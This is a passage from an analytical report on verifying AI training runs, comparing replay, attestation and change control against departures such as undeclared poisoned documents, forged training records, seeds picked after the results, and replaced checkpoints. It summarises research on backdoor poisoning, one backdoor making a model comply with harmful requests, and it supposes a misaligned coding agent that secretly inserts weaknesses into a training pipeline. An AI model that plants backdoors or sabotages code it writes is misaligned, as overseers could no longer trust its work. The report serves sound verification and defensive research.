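The extra time has a benefit when the two engines agree exactly. Rounding no longer makes on-policy training slightly off-policy, and engineers can rule out that mismatch as a cause of instability. Repeatability alone doesn't guarantee exact agreement if the engines use different layouts, as the 7 changed answers in deterministic BF16 show.

Determinism also makes debugging easier. Rhyner and colleagues point out that the tolerances engineers allow when comparing a new kernel with a reference version can let incorrect kernels pass. With exact sums, the two results must match, so any difference is a bug. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use bitwise alignment to debug production training of language models. Several of them work at ByteDance, as do two of the DASH researchers. Qiang and colleagues write that companies increasingly treat deterministic training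 as standard practice.

Whether these savings outweigh the added training time depends mostly on the size of the overhead. In a 60-day run, a 2% overhead adds a little over a day, and finding one obscure fault a day or two sooner would make up for it. An overhead of 44% would add 26 days, which faster debugging alone would rarely justify.

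## What each kind of evidence rules out

Whether slower training is worth it depends on what a verifier can learn from the result. Suppose the bank's reviewers approve a pipeline for the customer-service model, and the bank presents a checkpoint that it says came from that pipeline. Any of six things may have gone wrong:

- An engineer started the run with a learning rate that the reviewers never saw.
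- Somebody added a few undeclared documents to the training data.
- The bank trained with several seeds, kept the model it liked best and reported only that run.
- The machines used a different matrix multiplication kernel from the approved one.
- Somebody replaced the checkpoint after training.
- The approved code itself contains a mistake.

In the table below, exact replay means an independent verifier repeats every step with bitwise reproducible software. In sampled replay, the bank commits to its log, and the verifier then repeats a random 1% of the steps, allowing for rounding. In attested execution, a hardware report contains hashes of the software, the resolved configuration, the data and the checkpoint. In the last column, the bank controls and records every change, and the verifier compares the model's test scores with those of retrained copies.

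| Departure | Exact replay | Sampled replay | Attested execution | Change control and score comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed setting | Detects | Detects if the effect exceeds the tolerance | Detects if the program hashes the values it uses | Detects if the log is honest or the effect is large |
| A few undeclared documents | Detects | Often misses | Detects if the program hashes everything it reads | Misses if they get past the access controls |
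| Seed chosen afterwards | Misses, unless the seed was fixed in advance | The same | The same | Detects if the bank logs every run |
| Different kernel | Detects if the bits differ | Accepts small differences | Detects if the record covers compiled kernels | Misses, unless the log covers kernels or the model gets worse |
| Replaced checkpoint | Detects | Detects if the final hash predates the replacement | Detects if nothing changed the weights before hashing | Detects if the insider can't edit the list of hashes |
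| Flaw in the approved code | Misses | Misses | Misses | Comparison misses it; direct tests may detect it |

### A changed setting or kernel

Exact replay detects a change to any setting that affects the weights. For example, doubling the learning rate causes a mismatch at the first step where the new rate alters the weights. Changing the log directory causes no mismatch because it has no effect on them.

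Sampled replay also has a good chance, because a wrong learning rate usually alters nearly every step and even a small sample will include some of them. But the difference has to exceed the tolerance. Choi and colleagues measure it relative to how far the weights moved:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / [(‖Ŵ − W_0‖ + ‖W − W_0‖) / 2]

W_0 stands for the weights before the replayed stretch, W for the recorded weights after it, and Ŵ for the verifier's result. For a single step of plain gradient descent, if the bank used twice the approved learning rate, the recorded update is twice as long as the replayed one, and the error is 1/1.5, or about 67%. If the learning rate was 1% too high, the error is about 1%, which might pass as rounding.

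An attestation exposes a changed value if the program hashes the values it actually uses. But some libraries read environment variables directly, so a value can affect training without appearing in the resolved configuration. Reviewers can address this by having the program clear or record all environment variables when it starts.

With change control, launch software that automatically logs overrides would reveal an honest mistake. If an insider edits the log, reviewers have only the test scores, which reveal a change only if its effect stands out from the ordinary variation among runs.

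Whether a different kernel counts as a departure depends on what the reviewers approved. If they approved whichever kernel the library selects, any of the library's kernels is allowed. If they approved one kernel, exact replay detects a substitute that gives different bits, but someone then has to find out whether it rounds differently or makes mistakes. Sampled replay is designed to accept small differences between kernels, so it also accepts small mistakes. An attestation of the software image may miss kernels that the driver compiles after the program starts, so the record should include hashes of the compiled kernels.

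### A few undeclared documents

The figure of 250 malicious documents comes from an experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained all four sizes on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and used three seeds for each configuration, for a total of 72 models.

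The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them.

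The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens. The 250 documents therefore contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

The bank's situation is closer to a second set of experiments, in which Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For the Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

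These results are a problem for sampled replay because the number of altered steps may stay small even in a very long run. If k steps contain poisoned documents and each replay is certain to expose an altered step, a verifier who wants a 95% chance of catching at least one has to replay a share

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

of all steps. That is about 1.2% if 250 documents fall in 250 different steps, but 14% if they fall in 20 steps and 95% if they all fall in one.

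Nobody knows the smallest number of steps that can produce a lasting backdoor. Souly and colleagues have some evidence that packing the poisoned documents into fewer steps makes the attack harder. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using poisoned documents to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When these documents made up a larger share of each affected batch, the model needed to see more of them. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor, but they leave this for further study. If they are right, this would help a verifier who samples steps.

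Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that differed between runs. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and didn't test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic safety training. Applying their result to models much larger than 13 billion parameters is also an extrapolation. A low sampling rate may therefore be adequate against some attacks, but a reviewer can't assume that it is. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses much less compute than a full rerun will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in only a few documents.

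Exact replay would catch the undeclared documents because they change the update in whichever step uses them. Attestation would too, if the approved program hashes everything it reads. Comparing average scores is nearly useless here, since the model behaves normally without the trigger.

Replay and attestation do not rule out poison in the declared data. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 used for training, which let users get around the model's safety guardrails. If a manifest had listed those repositories, every replay would have matched and every attestation would have been valid. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) says that its own verification method guarantees only that training used the data provided. Finding poison takes other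 methods, such as looking for unusual clusters in the data or in the network's responses to it.

### False training records

A trainer may also try to pass sampled replay with an invented record. *Proof-of-Learning* does not prove that inventing one takes as much computation as honest training. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) produced false records that pass the original scheme's verification. In most of their tests, these records took less computation to produce than honest ones and had smaller replay errors. The attack relied on modifying the training data, which the original scheme allowed attackers to do.

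Choi and colleagues reply that tying the seed to the dataset removes much of that freedom. They believe their checks together stop every attack on proof-of-learning published by 2023 that would work at scale, but they call the checks heuristic and don't claim to have proved them secure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both proof of learning and the verification of training data as unsolved. An accepted proof-of-learning record is therefore useful evidence against careless mistakes, but not against skilled cheating.

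Data forging is a related attack that starts from a real run. The trainer replaces a batch in the record with different data that would have produced almost the same update. If the bank could do this, it could claim it had never trained on the complaint letters. Earlier papers argued that a verifier couldn't distinguish the resulting errors from ordinary rounding.

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues checked this by first measuring the rounding errors. They trained four small networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters, saved every checkpoint, and repeated each step ten times. In 32-bit arithmetic on the same type of GPU, the recomputed weights were always within about 10^−6 of the recorded ones.

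When every example in a batch was a substitute, the errors in forged records were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit arithmetic and FP16, and about 100 times the largest honest error in BF16, which rounds more coarsely. A verifier who had measured honest errors beforehand would reject all these records.

Replacing a single example is harder to detect. With one of 100 examples replaced in BF16, the forged error was about as large as the honest one or ten times larger, and it varied during training. This is closer to the bank's case, because the 312 complaint letters averaged about two per batch of 64. Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing attacks can't fool an informed verifier. Their evidence supports this well for whole batches but less well for single examples in BF16, a format common in language models. Their largest network was also tiny compared with a language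 model.

A verifier also needs the right tolerance to be "informed". Suliman and colleagues tested this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Replaying its training on the same GPU gave errors of about 10^−8, while switching between an RTX 4090 and a V100 raised them to about 10^−7. With deterministic software, the error was zero on the same GPU but about 10^−6 across the two. A verifier that set its tolerance by testing only its own GPU would reject an honest trainer who had used the other one. A tolerance wide enough to accept both GPUs also allows a forger's results to deviate more.

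Suliman and colleagues cite other researchers who would accept no error at all and have proved that existing forging methods can't achieve zero error. Suliman and colleagues call this standard unrealistic when the original hardware isn't available. Bitwise reproducible software resolves their objection, though it made OPEN-1B's training about five times slower.

With zero tolerance, a forger would need a different batch that gives exactly the same update. Suliman and colleagues found that infinitely many such batches can exist if the data can take any values. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that finding one made of valid data, such as images with whole-number pixel values, is computationally infeasible. Their analysis covers only simple fully connected networks.

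### A seed chosen after the results

A perfectly reproducible run can still use a seed that somebody picked for its results, because replaying the run gives no information about the seeds the trainer discarded.

Choosing among seeds can have a noticeable effect. Chang and colleagues found that the rate at which models failed to refuse harmful requests had a standard deviation of 3.44 percentage points. If this variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten models will on average be 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean:

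1.54 × 3.44 ≈ 5.3 percentage points

With a hundred models, the expected advantage is about 8.6 points. The chosen model may really be safer, so selection isn't necessarily dishonest. But its score makes the pipeline look better than it is, and some of the advantage may come from luck on the particular test prompts. An insider could also select for an unwanted trait that the bank doesn't test.

The order of the data needs review for similar reasons. Choi and colleagues cite research on attacks that steer training by reordering the data, which could work even if the manifest lists only harmless documents. Reviewers should therefore approve the procedure that generates the seed and the order, as well as the list of files. In OPEN-1B, a single seed, 42, determines both the initial weights and the data order, which gives developers less to choose than separate seeds would. Programmers often use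 42 out of habit, so Donaghy and colleagues probably didn't pick it by trying many seeds, but replaying the run can't confirm this.

Tying the seed to the data doesn't alone prevent a trainer from selecting among training runs. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the trainer still chooses a 32-bit number, so each dataset allows about 4.3 billion seeds. The trainer can honestly train with as many of them as it likes and release the best result.

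Committing to a seed before the run prevents the bank from switching to another one after seeing the results. The bank could, however, publish ten commitments and later mention only one. Reviewers can avoid this by keeping the register themselves and supplying part of the seed:

1. The bank commits to the code, settings and data by sending the reviewers a hash p of the complete pipeline.
2. The reviewers draw a random number r and record it with the date.
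3. The run uses the seed s = H(p ∘ r), the hash of the two joined together.

The bank can't try out the seed in advance because r doesn't exist until the pipeline is final. If it wants another seed, it has to ask for one, and the reviewers can see how many it has used. They should also count an abandoned run as a result and ask why the run stopped. Replay or attestation shows that the released model came from the assigned seed. Without either, the bank could train privately with other seeds and pretend that the best model came from the assigned one.

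### A replaced checkpoint

If somebody replaces the checkpoint after training, comparing the new file's hash with the recorded one reveals the change without any replay. This works with all four approaches if the bank published the hash before the replacement and somebody checks the file in use. With change control alone, the list of hashes must be stored where the insider can't edit it.

If the replacement happened before the bank recorded the hash, the last training step no longer leads to the final weights. Replaying the whole run exactly would reveal the mismatch. A verifier who replays only a sample of the steps should always include the last ones, but may still miss a small alteration. Choi and colleagues warn that their method can't detect slight changes to the weights, which may be enough to insert a backdoor.

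Attestation can miss a replacement that an attacker makes while the program is running but before the program hashes the weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues also describe attacks on routing, the part of a server that chooses which model answers each request. An attacker can manipulate this choice without changing any model or code, so the bank's server could hold the right checkpoint, with the right hash, while another model answers some customers.

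### Who holds the hardware

Every entry for attested execution also depends on the chips being secure. Chantasantitam and colleagues trust the processor's hardware and firmware. Their security analysis excludes physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through signals such as timing or power use.

This assumption is reasonable for a bank that rents cloud servers, since a dishonest employee of the bank can't open the machines. It is much weaker for an AI developer with its own data centre, which can keep the processors for years. If the developer extracted a signing key, it could put valid signatures on reports for runs that never took place. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only after somebody discovers the theft.

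Reuel and colleagues list tamper-resistant hardware as an open problem. A regulator who suspects the developer should therefore also inspect the machines or have someone else replay part of the run.

### A flaw in the approved code

Replay and attestation compare the update function that ran, f̃, with the approved function f. Neither compares f with what the reviewers believed f would do. If the reviewers misread a line of code, running f faithfully will still produce a checkpoint that reflects their mistake.

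While Gensyn was developing OPEN-1B, a kernel returned zero for some of the gradients. Donaghy and colleagues noticed the problem because the overall size of the gradients began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens, more than a quarter of the length of the final run. They found the cause by investigating this trend, not by comparing hashes.

An auditor can be certain of the code and the data, but still has to find out what the model learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues are right that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but they go too far in saying that it lets an auditor be absolutely certain which biases may be present.

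Comparing the model with retrained copies doesn't reveal the flaw either, because the copies have it too. Direct tests can reveal it if they cover the affected behaviour.

### Pipelines that AI systems write

The reviewers' judgement matters most when an AI system wrote the pipeline and people find it hard to read. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent in 2028 that attackers have secretly trained to insert weaknesses. It makes subtle errors, such as mishandling edge cases in login code, but rarely enough that its work looks normal. They also include misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, so the agent might insert weaknesses on its own initiative.

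If an agent deliberately put a weakness in the training pipeline, reviewers would have to find it before approving the code. After that, successful replays and valid attestations would only confirm that the flawed code ran as approved. An honest agent can cause the same problem by writing more code than anyone can follow. Reviewers may approve a function that mixes the training data because they like the agent's description of it. If the same agent also writes the tests, the code and the tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

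The bank could ask for the parts of the pipeline that select data and update the weights to be short enough to read in full. Reviewers could also test those parts on small inputs with known answers. For instance, they could mislabel a complaint letter as a chat transcript, put it in a test dataset and see whether the filter removes it. In the bank's original run, 312 letters with that label got through.
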